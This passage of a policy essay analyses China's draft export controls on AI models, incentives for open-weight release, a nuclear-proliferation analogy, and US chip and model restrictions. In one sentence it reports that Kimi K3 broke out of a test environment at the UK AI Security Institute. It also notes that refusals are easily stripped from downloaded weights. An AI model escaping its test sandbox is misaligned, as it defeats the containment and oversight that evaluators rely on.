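The draft also excludes technology already public, so anyone abroad can keep using K3's published weights without a license. Moonshot would still need a license to export covered technology it has kept private, such as its training code. ChinaTalk points out that the exclusion gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

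None of these conditions measures how dangerous a model is. K3 would need a license because of its size, despite its weak hacking results, while a smaller model with better hacking skills might need one only if it placed high in some ranking. The entries on malicious code and vulnerability discovery address the risk more directly, but they depend on technical thresholds that are hard to apply to a general model. A regulator could class a model like Mythos as a vulnerability-discovery tool, which needs a license, or as malicious-code technology, which no company could export.

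### Why publishing would be easier than selling

The Commerce Ministry told reporters how it would treat different ways of offering a model abroad. The Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家) reproduced its answers in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| The company answers queries through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
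| Users run a lightweight version on their own devices | Outside the controls |
| Users download weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| The company publishes new weights | Automatic license |
| The company runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic license possible |
| The company installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | License required |

The ministry says companies with automatic licenses could export practically as soon as they file. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describes the existing procedure for an ordinary license to export restricted technology, which is much slower. The exporter must apply to local authorities before serious negotiations begin, and they have 30 working days to decide. Once the parties sign a contract, the exporter applies again,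 and the ministry has another 15 working days. The two reviews can take up to nine weeks, not counting the negotiations.

If the main concern is misuse, this licensing arrangement is backward. Moonshot would need an ordinary license to install a new model privately at a bank in Frankfurt, although the bank is easy to identify and has no reason to share the weights. But Moonshot could publish the same weights to everyone, including criminals, under an automatic license, and the bank could then download them. Companies impatient with the paperwork would have a new reason to choose open release.

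The arrangement makes more sense if Beijing wants to stop foreign companies from acquiring Chinese technology privately while keeping the benefits of openness. Under it, a tool for finding software flaws, which is perhaps the most important dual-use capability, might get an automatic license if its developer made it open source. Technologies under the malicious-code entry could not, because they are banned and automatic licenses are available only for restricted technologies.

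Even an automatic license would give officials a record of each covered release and a point at which they could step in, which they lacked when Moonshot published K3. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it could shut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now. How much control the state would gain depends on whether officials look at a filing before the weights go online, and Akin notes that the ministry has not released all the details.

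### Registration before the final rules

From the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register exports of any listed technology with the Commerce Ministry, including exports already under way. The requirement covers transfers of ownership, licenses for foreign use and changes that put a technology under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no precedent for the registration requirement in earlier revisions. The registration form has a place for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases.

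DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered within a week. Yuyuan Tantian said both then went ahead with open releases and foreign licensing, as reported in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. MiniMax said its registration covered some recently released models and some it was about to release. So registration wasn't a de facto ban. But state media chose to publicize these two cases, and a company that officials had talked out of a release would probably keep quiet about it.

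The comment period closed on November 15. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) defended the revisions but still called them proposals. An article by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer dated December 3 also describes the text as a consultation draft, though the firm may have written it earlier. The license requirements and bans were therefore probably still proposals in early December, while registration was already compulsory.

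### Product changes after the announcement

In November, Ding and Anderson reported that leading Chinese developers had begun to release advanced models with weaker offensive cyber abilities. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest Qwen flagship without publishing its weights.

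Developers can make a model worse at cyberattacks by leaving material about them out of its training data. This may last longer than training the model to refuse, because someone who downloads the weights can remove refusals fairly easily but needs data and compute to teach a missing skill. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, considers this filtering a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but says no method can remove the risk completely.

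In July Webster had named two signs that the government was limiting open models: a laboratory that used to publish its best model started keeping it closed, or open models appeared with limits the government had required. The November releases only partly match these signs. Alibaba had already withheld several flagships that year, apparently for commercial reasons. Tencent and Moonshot did limit their models, but Ding and Anderson report only that they did so after the government's proposal, not that anyone ordered it.

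The proposal gave them a good reason, though. If the final rules ban exports of malicious-code technology, a developer will want its model to be clearly below the threshold. There were other pressures. In October CrowdStrike reported Vapor Panda's use of DeepSeek. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities would grow strong enough to do real harm, and that biological abilities would soon follow. A company that believed this might have reduced its model's abilities without government pressure.

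Ding and Anderson give no test scores, so the size of the reductions is unknown. The British and American institutes could measure it by giving K3.1 Pro the same tests as K3. If the reductions are real and hard to undo, they could matter more than a delay would, just as safeguards matter more than delay in Commey's baseline.

### Does Beijing tighten control when it feels strong?

In July 2025, more than a year before Announcement 48, Singer and Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that Chinese AI policy follows a cycle. When leaders think the country is technologically vulnerable, they treat technology as a source of economic growth and regulate lightly, and when they feel strong, they reassert control. Their paper divides the years since 2017 into four periods.

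| Period | Policy |
|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Heavy investment and little regulation, while China tried to catch up |
| 2020 to late 2022 | A crackdown on technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Looser rules, after ChatGPT left China feeling behind |
| Since early 2025 | Confidence after R1, but a weak economy |

In the first period, China's share of the world's equity funding for AI startups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. The economy was still growing about 6.5% a year, and the internet regulator had only a marginal role in AI policy.

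The events of 2026 fit the cycle fairly well. Chinese models came closer to the frontier, and restrictions followed. Charles Li of TeamT5 similarly told Bloomberg that as China's models catch up with American ones, Beijing increasingly sees their cyber capabilities as strategic assets.

But Singer and Sheehan made no firm prediction. They thought Beijing's next steps were unusually hard to anticipate because technological confidence and economic growth, the two main influences on policy, had begun to move in opposite directions for the first time since 2017. Confidence favored control, while a weak economy favored letting companies grow. The draft's combination of licenses and easy exceptions could reflect both pressures, but it is weak evidence for the theory, which allowed for either more control or less. The theory also does not specify how long a response should take, and Announcement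 48 came 21 months after R1.

The fear of Mythos fits Singer and Sheehan's cycle less well. According to Reuters' sources, the officials who discussed restrictions were worried about an American model that China could not match. In the cycle, feeling vulnerable leads to looser rules. Perhaps officials felt strong enough to control exports but also vulnerable to an attack. If so, a single scale from weakness to strength is too simple.

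The US rule on remote access to chips could provide a better test. If the rule slows Moonshot as much as the company fears, and Chinese developers fall further behind, the cycle implies that Beijing will relax its controls. If Beijing instead tightens them because American models have become more dangerous, security fears will be the better explanation.

### Safety, intellectual property and bargaining power

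The ministry cites safety as its reason. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry's spokesperson says that tools for generating and modifying malicious code could threaten national security and "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors obtained them. In early November, the state planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers.

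Much of the draft looks more like protection of intellectual property. Registration covers sales, licenses and changes of control. ChinaTalk reads the inclusion of changes of control as turning the Manus decision into general rules, which a startup could not escape by moving to Singapore. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, who says updating the catalogue helps stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. Global Times' commentary *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* complains that US investment rules have led some American funds to make the Chinese companies they invest in relocate, and mentions an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its whole team to the United States.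 Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper group, so these articles are good evidence of how officials want to justify the policy, but not of what they say in private.

The draft also covers ultrathin silicon wafers, which supports this reading. The wafers have little to do with AI safety, but they come from another industry in which China is ahead.

Bargaining power could be a further motive. China added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold its American business. The Associated Press report *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, carried by Boston 25 News, notes that the new proposal came while Beijing and Washington were making progress in talks on AI safety and on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors told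 Bloomberg that Beijing was signaling it would not stand still just because relations with the West were steadier. The ministry also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and it could make other countries wait longer for licenses.

The automatic license for open release is the main problem for the property explanation. If officials mainly wanted to protect inventions, the most obvious step would be to stop developers from publishing the best models' weights. A partial answer is that developers usually keep their training methods and code private, and the draft would control several of those technologies once a model crossed a threshold. Officials may have decided that China gains more abroad from releasing the weights than it loses by giving them away.

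The motives may also overlap. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that the protection of intellectual property affects national security, and that strict protection helps to prevent major risks. He may therefore see keeping control of a model as the same task whether the model is valuable or dangerous.

### How well each view fits

| View | What it predicted for 2025 and 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
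| A state short of compute gains from open release | Beijing would protect open release even while adding controls | Good: K3 went ahead, and open releases would get automatic licenses |
| Companies, not the government, drive open release | Choices would differ by company, without state orders | Good until October, less certain afterward |
| Open release favors whoever has the most compute | Beijing would allow releases while behind and withhold a model that took the lead | Not yet tested |
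| The state should control dangerous capability and leave the rest open | Limits would fall on offensive abilities | Mixed: the malicious-code ban and November's products fit, the size thresholds do not |
| The draft protects property and bargaining power | Limits would fall on takeovers and private deals, and cover other leading industries | Good, except for the easy treatment of published weights |
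| Beijing tightens control when it feels strong | Restrictions would follow success | Fair, but the prediction was loose |

The argument about compute remains untested because no Chinese model has clearly overtaken the best American ones. Part of the draft fits the argument. The top-ten condition applies at the time of export, and the ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, so models would become easier to export as they fell behind. But the automatic license for open release would cover a model ranked first in the world as well as one ranked tenth. A government that feared handing its best model to a rival with far more chips would not have written the license that way, unless it expected to change the rule before that model arrived.

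The safety and property explanations are harder to separate, since each accounts for only part of the draft. If a developer wanted to publish a model that is excellent at hacking, officials would have to choose. They would be putting commercial and diplomatic aims first if they treated it as a restricted model and issued the automatic license. They would be putting security first if they classed it as malicious-code technology, or delayed the license while ministries repaired their own systems.

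## What weaker states did with nuclear technology

The commercial benefits of open release come almost entirely from general models. A state would need some other reason to spread a dangerous capability on purpose, and the history of nuclear weapons suggests one. For decades, some states helped others develop nuclear weapons even though the recipients might one day threaten them. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that they did so mainly to limit what stronger states could do. If AI works the same way, a state short of compute could gain by spreading even a model that is good at hacking. Kroenig's theory covers only nuclear weapons, so applying it to open weights is an extrapolation.

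### Who loses when nuclear weapons spread

Kroenig published the theory in a 2009 journal article, *Exporting the Bomb*, and expanded it in a 2010 book of the same title. He calls one state powerful relative to another if it could invade the other with ground troops. By this definition, the United States is powerful relative to Iran, but most countries are not.

When a state acquires nuclear weapons, any state strong enough to invade it loses a good deal. Kroenig (2010), in a Cato Institute paper also called *Exporting the Bomb*, lists five losses. Invading becomes much riskier, and threats to invade become harder to believe. Regional crises may pull in the stronger state, which also has to divert diplomats, soldiers and spies to watching the new arsenal. Its promises of protection give it less influence over countries that have their own bombs. A country too weak to invade, threaten or protect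 anyone has none of these losses, and it gains if the new arsenal restrains a stronger rival.

Kroenig draws three predictions from this. The more powerful a state is relative to another, the less likely it is to help that state acquire nuclear weapons. It is more likely to help if the two have a common enemy. It is less likely to help if it depends on a superpower for its security, because superpowers have interests everywhere and will press their dependents not to spread the bomb.

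### Kroenig's data and cases

Kroenig counts only "sensitive" assistance, which he defines as state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade material, or plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*. His data cover 1951 to 2000. The possible suppliers are nuclear-armed states and others that had mastered parts of the nuclear fuel cycle, and the possible recipients are all states without nuclear weapons, according to IGERT's *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, a page from the American graduate program that supported his doctoral research. He tested statistically which conditions correlated with assistance, then examined individual cases.

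*Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (Good Authority, 2008) reports that all three predictions held up. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, were also less likely to provide nuclear help. Economic motives seemed to matter little. IGERT adds that states sometimes provided nuclear help for profit, but not when it would undermine their own security.

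The book examines four sets of transfers in detail.

| Supplier and recipient | Years | Main help | Shared adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union to China | 1958–60 | Key parts for enrichment and plutonium plants, training | United States |
| France to Israel | 1959–65 | Reactor, plutonium plant, weapon design | Egypt |
| China to Pakistan | 1981–86 | Highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology, weapon design | India |
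| Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea | 1987–2002 | Enrichment technology, weapon design | United States |

France's nuclear cooperation with Israel fits the theory best. France was fighting a rebellion in Algeria that Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, supported, and an Israeli bomb would restrain Egypt but not France. The United States feared that a regional clash could grow into a superpower war, and tried to stop the cooperation. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), reviewing *Exporting the Bomb*, thinks French archives support Kroenig's account.

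The Soviet Union fits the theory worst, because it could have sent an army into China. Kroenig (2009) explains in a companion article, *Importing the Bomb*, that Moscow feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 and wanted China to be able to deter one. The common enemy apparently mattered more to Moscow than the danger of arming a neighbor. That is plausible, but the theory doesn't specify how to weigh a common enemy against the supplier's own power, so it could have explained a Soviet refusal just as well.

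A supplier that chooses its recipient carefully can still misjudge how long the two will stay on good terms. Soviet leaders soon regretted helping China. According to George Michael's review of *Exporting the Bomb*, they ended their help in 1960, China tested a bomb in 1964, and by the late 1960s Moscow was considering an attack on the Chinese arsenal.

### Whether the help made a difference

A supplier can restrain its rival this way only if the recipient would otherwise have failed to build nuclear weapons or taken much longer. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and three of them (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig finds that such assistance made a state more likely to acquire them.

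He writes that a proven design saves years of work and that experienced engineers can pass on skills that no document contains. An enrichment centrifuge spins at about 300 meters per second, roughly the speed of sound, and beginners often lose control of it. When China supplied enrichment technology to Pakistan, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was working. Iraq, by contrast, tried several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 and spent billions of dollars without producing a bomb. He adds that help saves money and can get a program past the point where foreign pressure might stop it. By the time American intelligence understood how advanced Israel's program was, Washington had few options left.

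Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler dispute the statistical result in *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*. They find that it no longer holds once the analysis includes broader measures of each state's capacity. If they are right, most countries that received help could have built a bomb without it. The case histories still suggest that help saved time, but a supplier that only speeds up its partner restrains its rival for a shorter period. Open release has the same weakness when recipients could already rent or download something nearly as good.

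### Criticisms of the theory

Wellerstein mainly objects that Kroenig treats each state as a single decision-maker. The hardest case is A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose network supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Kroenig, quoted by the Wilson Center, argues that Khan had the government's support and that senior officials "hoped to impose strategic costs on the United States". Wellerstein accepts that people at very high levels were involved to some degree, but he doubts that anyone can say whose strategy it was. A sum too small to interest a government can be very attractive to the people who handle the sale, so data on national economies may not reveal the motive.

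Michael also thinks Kroenig gives too little weight to money. He cites North Korea's help to Syria and Russia's to Iran, and calls money "the glue" that held Khan's network together. China's AI companies similarly have commercial reasons for open release, so it is unclear whether Beijing wanted to restrain the United States.

There are also very few cases, so it matters a great deal which ones Kroenig's definition of sensitive assistance leaves out. It excludes Britain's part in the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first American bombs, although Wellerstein notes that the United States essentially accepted that this would lead to a British bomb. A powerful state helping an ally is the kind of case that would count against Kroenig's theory.

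The record for civilian nuclear technology is much larger. Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Suppliers favored their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and democracies favored other democracies. So states chose their partners for strategic reasons even when they were selling reactors meant for generating electricity.

The evidence conflicts on whether those civilian sales helped nuclear weapons spread. Fuhrmann cites a finding that countries receiving nuclear aid are more likely to seek and acquire weapons, while Michael reports that Kroenig found no such effect for civilian cooperation that excluded sensitive technology. Kroenig's result is encouraging for any plan to publish general AI models and withhold dangerous ones. But a programming model's ability to find software flaws is much harder to withhold than uranium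 enrichment, which takes a separate plant that a supplier can leave out of the sale.

### China's change of policy

China has received nuclear help, supplied it and opposed further spread. In 1963 it called the treaty banning most nuclear tests a fraud and argued that nuclear weapons in socialist hands served peace. In 1965, after China's first nuclear test, Foreign Minister Chen Yi said it would be better if more countries had atomic bombs.

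China acted more cautiously than it spoke. According to Kroenig, Egypt asked China for sensitive nuclear assistance after the Soviet Union had refused, and China refused too. China could not have invaded Egypt and had no obvious reason to fear an Egyptian bomb, so by Kroenig's logic it had little to lose by helping. It may have had little to spare so soon after its first test. Still, China passed up a chance to create another nuclear state, even though it believed any new one would weaken the superpowers.

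Pakistan was different because it could restrain India, China's neighbor and rival. Michael writes that China also got advanced centrifuge technology, which Khan had stolen in Europe, in return for giving Pakistan weapon blueprints and 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Michael dates the exchange from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, somewhat later than Kroenig does.

China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and the NPT in March 1992, but its exports were not fully consistent with its new position at first. In the mid-1990s a Chinese company sold centrifuge magnets to Pakistan. In 1996, after Washington considered sanctions, Beijing promised not to help nuclear facilities that lacked international inspection.

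Scholars explain the change in different ways. Kroenig attributes it partly to China's growing military strength. In a passage quoted by Good Authority, he suggests that as China began to consider sending forces abroad, it worried more that distant nuclear arsenals could constrain those forces. Evan Medeiros, in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), gives a large role to American diplomacy, which combined sanctions with offers of cooperation. Alastair Iain Johnston, in *Social States* (2008), argues that taking part in international institutions changed how Chinese officials thought about security and made them more concerned with China's image.

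Kroenig's explanation does not easily account for why China joined the NPT in 1992, when it still had little ability to send forces far from its borders. Concern for its reputation explains the timing better. France had announced in 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the treaty's five recognized nuclear powers outside it, while Beijing was trying to recover from its isolation after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. American pressure best explains China's 1996 promise. Military strength may explain why China kept opposing the spread of nuclear weapons after those pressures had eased.

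These explanations lead to different predictions about AI. If China restricts a capability once it is powerful enough that the capability's spread would limit its own actions, it should tighten controls on AI as its models and military forces get stronger. If reputation or foreign pressure matters more, its controls will depend on what other governments do and what Beijing hopes to get from those governments.

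### When a new capability helps the weak

Whereas Kroenig's theory is about who wants a capability to spread, Michael Horowitz examines who can use it after it spreads, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His *adoption-capacity theory* considers two requirements. Financial intensity is how much money an innovation takes to adopt, which is lower if civilian industry already makes the equipment. Organizational capital is an armed force's capacity to change how it recruits, trains and fights.

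Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganization, so few navies have adopted them and rich states kept the advantage for decades. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require less reorganization, and a supplier can reduce the cost, as France did for Israel. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a group to change how it works, and newer groups adopted it more readily than old ones. A capability that needs little money and little reorganization should help weaker actors soonest, since almost anyone can adopt it and the first users cannot stay ahead for long.

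In a 2018 article, Horowitz applied the theory to AI and argued that military uses similar to commercial ones would spread quickly. Open weights lower the financial barrier further, because the user pays only to run the model.

A small group can direct an automated attack without reorganizing much, but defending a country requires thousands of organizations to install patches promptly. By Horowitz's reasoning, open release therefore gives weak actors a means of attack sooner than it gives weak states a defense.

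### Chosen recipients and everyone else

The suppliers Kroenig studied chose whom to help. China could give Pakistan a weapon design without giving it to Taiwan, which had considered building a bomb before American opposition led it to stop. If China had published the design, Taiwan could have used it too, and Khan would not have needed to offer China centrifuge technology in return for it.

Suppose a weak state scores each recipient by how much the recipient's new capability restrains a stronger rival, minus how much it endangers the weak state.

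| Recipient (illustration) | Restraint on the rival | Danger to the supplier | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 10 | 1 | +9 |
| Neutral country | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Supplier's enemy | 0 | 12 | −12 |

The supplier gains 10 if it helps only the partner and the neutral country, but loses 2 if it publishes the capability. Kroenig's argument supports the selective policy and could count against the open one. But if the enemy already has something just as good, the enemy's row falls to zero and publication also yields 10. That may be true of American agencies, as the Zhipu engineer argued, but not of criminals or separatists.

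A state can choose who gets its AI if it offers only hosted access or sends the weights privately to a few governments. China's proposed export controls are a step toward such selection, but the automatic license for open release would still let a company give its weights to everyone.

The 50 kilograms of uranium that China reportedly sent to Pakistan were no longer available for Chinese bombs, whereas an AI developer keeps its model's weights however many copies others make. Pakistan also needed Chinese technicians on site, while a downloaded model is ready to run. But the recipient needs chips to run it, much as the owner of a bomb design needs uranium, and many governments would have to rent those chips from American companies.

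Nuclear weapons and open AI models differ most in how well they let a weaker state restrain a stronger one. A few nuclear weapons can deter an invasion even if the invader has thousands, because the invader would risk losing a city. An open model gives its users no comparable threat. A state with more compute can run more copies to find and repair flaws in its own software, so extra compute stays useful in a way that extra warheads do not. An attack that shut down a power grid would be serious, but threatening one would be a much less reliable way to deter an invasion, since the attack might fail and the flaw it exploits might be fixed within a week.

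## Open-weight policy in the United States and in countries with few chips

American pressure helped persuade China in 1996 to stop assisting nuclear facilities that were not under international inspection. The United States would find it harder to stop a Chinese company from releasing model weights, because the company can publish them without shipping anything. But the United States can change what China gains by publishing. It can make chips scarcer, restrict the use of Chinese models, support American competitors or negotiate limits with China. Some of these policies could give Chinese developers more reason to publish.

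### Why the AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first American export control on model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. As Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains, the rule covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporting their weights to any destination required a license unless an exception applied, and BIS would normally refuse a license for destinations outside a list of 18 allies and partners. The list included France but not India or Singapore.

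The rule did not cover published weights. American export controls generally do not apply to public technology, and BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. The exemption made little difference at first. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest open models at the time, had taken about 3.8×10²⁵ operations to train, well below the threshold.

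BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, reasoning that nobody would steal a model when a better one was free. If a Chinese developer had published a model stronger than some of America's closed models, the control would no longer have applied to those American models.

The arrangement favored publication over private sale, as Announcement 48 later would in China. An American developer would have needed a license to install a top closed model on an Indian bank's servers, and would probably have been refused one. The bank could still have downloaded any open model, including a Chinese one.

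BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026. The formal rescission removed the country tiers and the export category for weights, according to National Law Review (2026), so American export rules now have no category for open or closed weights. The government can still act against a particular model, as it did in June 2026 when Commerce told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5.

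### Limits on renting chips abroad

The rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule also restricts Chinese companies' use of rented chips. BIS (2026) announced it on November 15 and described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

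Earlier controls mainly applied to the delivery of chips, so a Chinese company could rent servers in Malaysia and use hardware it was not allowed to buy. The new rule puts the duty on whoever supplies or holds the chips. A supplier needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data center that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's conversion of this threshold to about 750 H100 chips, at about 16,000 units each. The rule also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo.

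Chips in several buildings count together toward the threshold if the data centers share work as one system. An operator also needs a license before it turns chips it already has over to a Chinese customer on that scale. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If a data center's operator cannot or will not identify its customers, the supplier must presume a violation unless it can resolve the doubt.

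The threshold is low enough to affect inference as well as training. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked chips. If those were H100s, 750 would be enough for 11 installations, which is very few for a company with customers around the world.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of the compute in clusters suitable for training the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. The Institute for Progress, a think tank cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, projects that rented chips will make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026. In ChinaTalk's model, for every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops, China's frontier compute is delayed by slightly more than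 a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay it by five or six months. The delay in capability would probably be shorter, because Chinese developers can distill American models and copy proven methods.

How much the rule stops depends on enforcement and on several gaps:

- Data centers may serve Chinese companies without a license if the chips do nothing but recommend products or content. ChinaTalk believes that ByteDance provides 69% of the revenue of the company that runs the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia. BIS would have to check that those chips only rank videos and never train a language model.
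- The rule does not currently cover data centers inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* that Chinese companies were already exploring rentals in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China.
- BIS may lack the legal authority. It used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, and it had supported a bill to give it this power. The House passed the bill, but it has been stuck in the Senate for more than ten months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

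The rule could also make Chinese companies either more or less open. The argument that it would make them more open starts with a developer that has more customers than it can serve. Suppose customers want 100 units of a model's output, and half of that demand would go to other hosts if the developer published the weights.

| Units the developer has chips to serve (illustration) | Sales if the model is closed | Sales if the weights are public | Sales lost by publishing |
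|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The developer with chips for only 40 units loses no sales by publishing, because it would have turned away the customers who leave. Any royalty from the other hosts is extra income. Moonshot was close to this position in July, when it stopped taking new subscribers. The table leaves out price, however, and competition from other hosts would probably force the developer to charge its remaining customers less.

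The new rule cuts Chinese companies off from the chips they rent, but it does not obviously affect an Indian or American host that downloads K3 and serves its own customers. Foreign hosts therefore become more valuable to Moonshot as its own capacity shrinks. The chip shortage also pushes developers toward Huawei, which benefits when a popular open model runs well on its chips. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei chips, with a target of 2027.

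But a developer that cannot train a new model has nothing new to publish. Moonshot expects the rule to stretch the time between its major releases to a year or more, and a company with one important model a year may try harder to charge for it. Scarcity probably still strengthens the motive to publish any given model, while reducing the number of good models to publish. That may be acceptable to Washington if its main aim is to slow China down, but it would be a poor way to limit open release.

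### Bans on using or hosting Chinese models

Kimi K3 led US officials to consider more direct measures. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that senior officials then spent weeks considering sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. Sharma adds that the administration was reportedly weighing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting the models.

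Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and more than 20 other companies answered with an open letter on July 24. They warned that "premature restrictions" on open models would hurt competition. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that they also warned the restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems. The companies disputed that closed models are safer, saying they can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, which appears to be a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

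Both sides had money at stake, since free models help cloud and chip companies but take sales from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed the letter, but The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models.

The administration backed away from broad measures, at least for a time. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had put no Chinese model maker on the Entity List over distillation. Existing federal restrictions apply mostly to the government's own purchases. For example, the annual defense bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. A source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia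 in November that developers there still feared a wider ban.

A ban on hosting would be fairly easy to enforce, because a few large companies hold most of the American cloud market and advertise the models they offer. A ban on possessing the files would be much harder to enforce, because a company can run a downloaded model in its own building without telling anyone, or retrain it and rename it. Regulators would have to decide how much retraining makes a model American, and Cursor's coding agent, built partly with Kimi, would be an early test case.

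Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful. American courts have in several cases treated computer code as speech, which the Constitution protects. If Congress passed a ban and the courts upheld it, banks and hospitals would obey it but criminals would not. A ban would also have denied Hugging Face the Chinese model it used to analyze the July intrusion, while leaving the same model available to attackers.

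Restrictions in the United States would reduce the benefits of openness for China without reducing the security risk. Moonshot would lose the use of American hosts' chips and any royalties from those hosts, and its free models would put less pressure on American prices. Spies and criminals would still have the weights. If the Chinese government were already worried about misuse, it could more easily justify keeping models closed.

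A narrower ban could instead encourage Chinese developers to publish their weights. If the United States barred Americans only from sending data to Chinese servers, they could still use Chinese models through American hosts. Publishing the weights would then be the only way for a Chinese developer to reach American users, which was already one of Zhipu's main reasons for releasing its models openly.

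The New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on specific models. If such bans depended on a model's measured ability to carry out cyberattacks, Chinese developers would have a reason to weaken that ability before release to keep their American customers. Tencent and Moonshot took steps of that kind in November, though apparently not because of any American rule. Washington would need a credible test of that ability. It told companies on August 4 that its new voluntary testing program would exempt open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. But the government can test a published model without the developer's cooperation, and CAISI had already helped assess K3.

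### American open models

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that open models had strategic value because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. It said the government should encourage American open models but left the decision to publish with developers. It also proposed giving startups and universities better access to compute. OpenAI released two open-weight models the next month. In August 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration was interested in supporting American open-source AI.

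Nvidia has been the most active American company in open-weight AI. In March 2026 it formed the Nemotron Coalition, in which developers including France's Mistral and India's Sarvam share research, data and computing resources to build open models. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that wider use of open AI can increase demand for Nvidia's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such reason to give their best models away. Sharma thinks that American laboratories treat open models as a side project, and that Washington's programs for exporting American AI have mostly not been put into practice.

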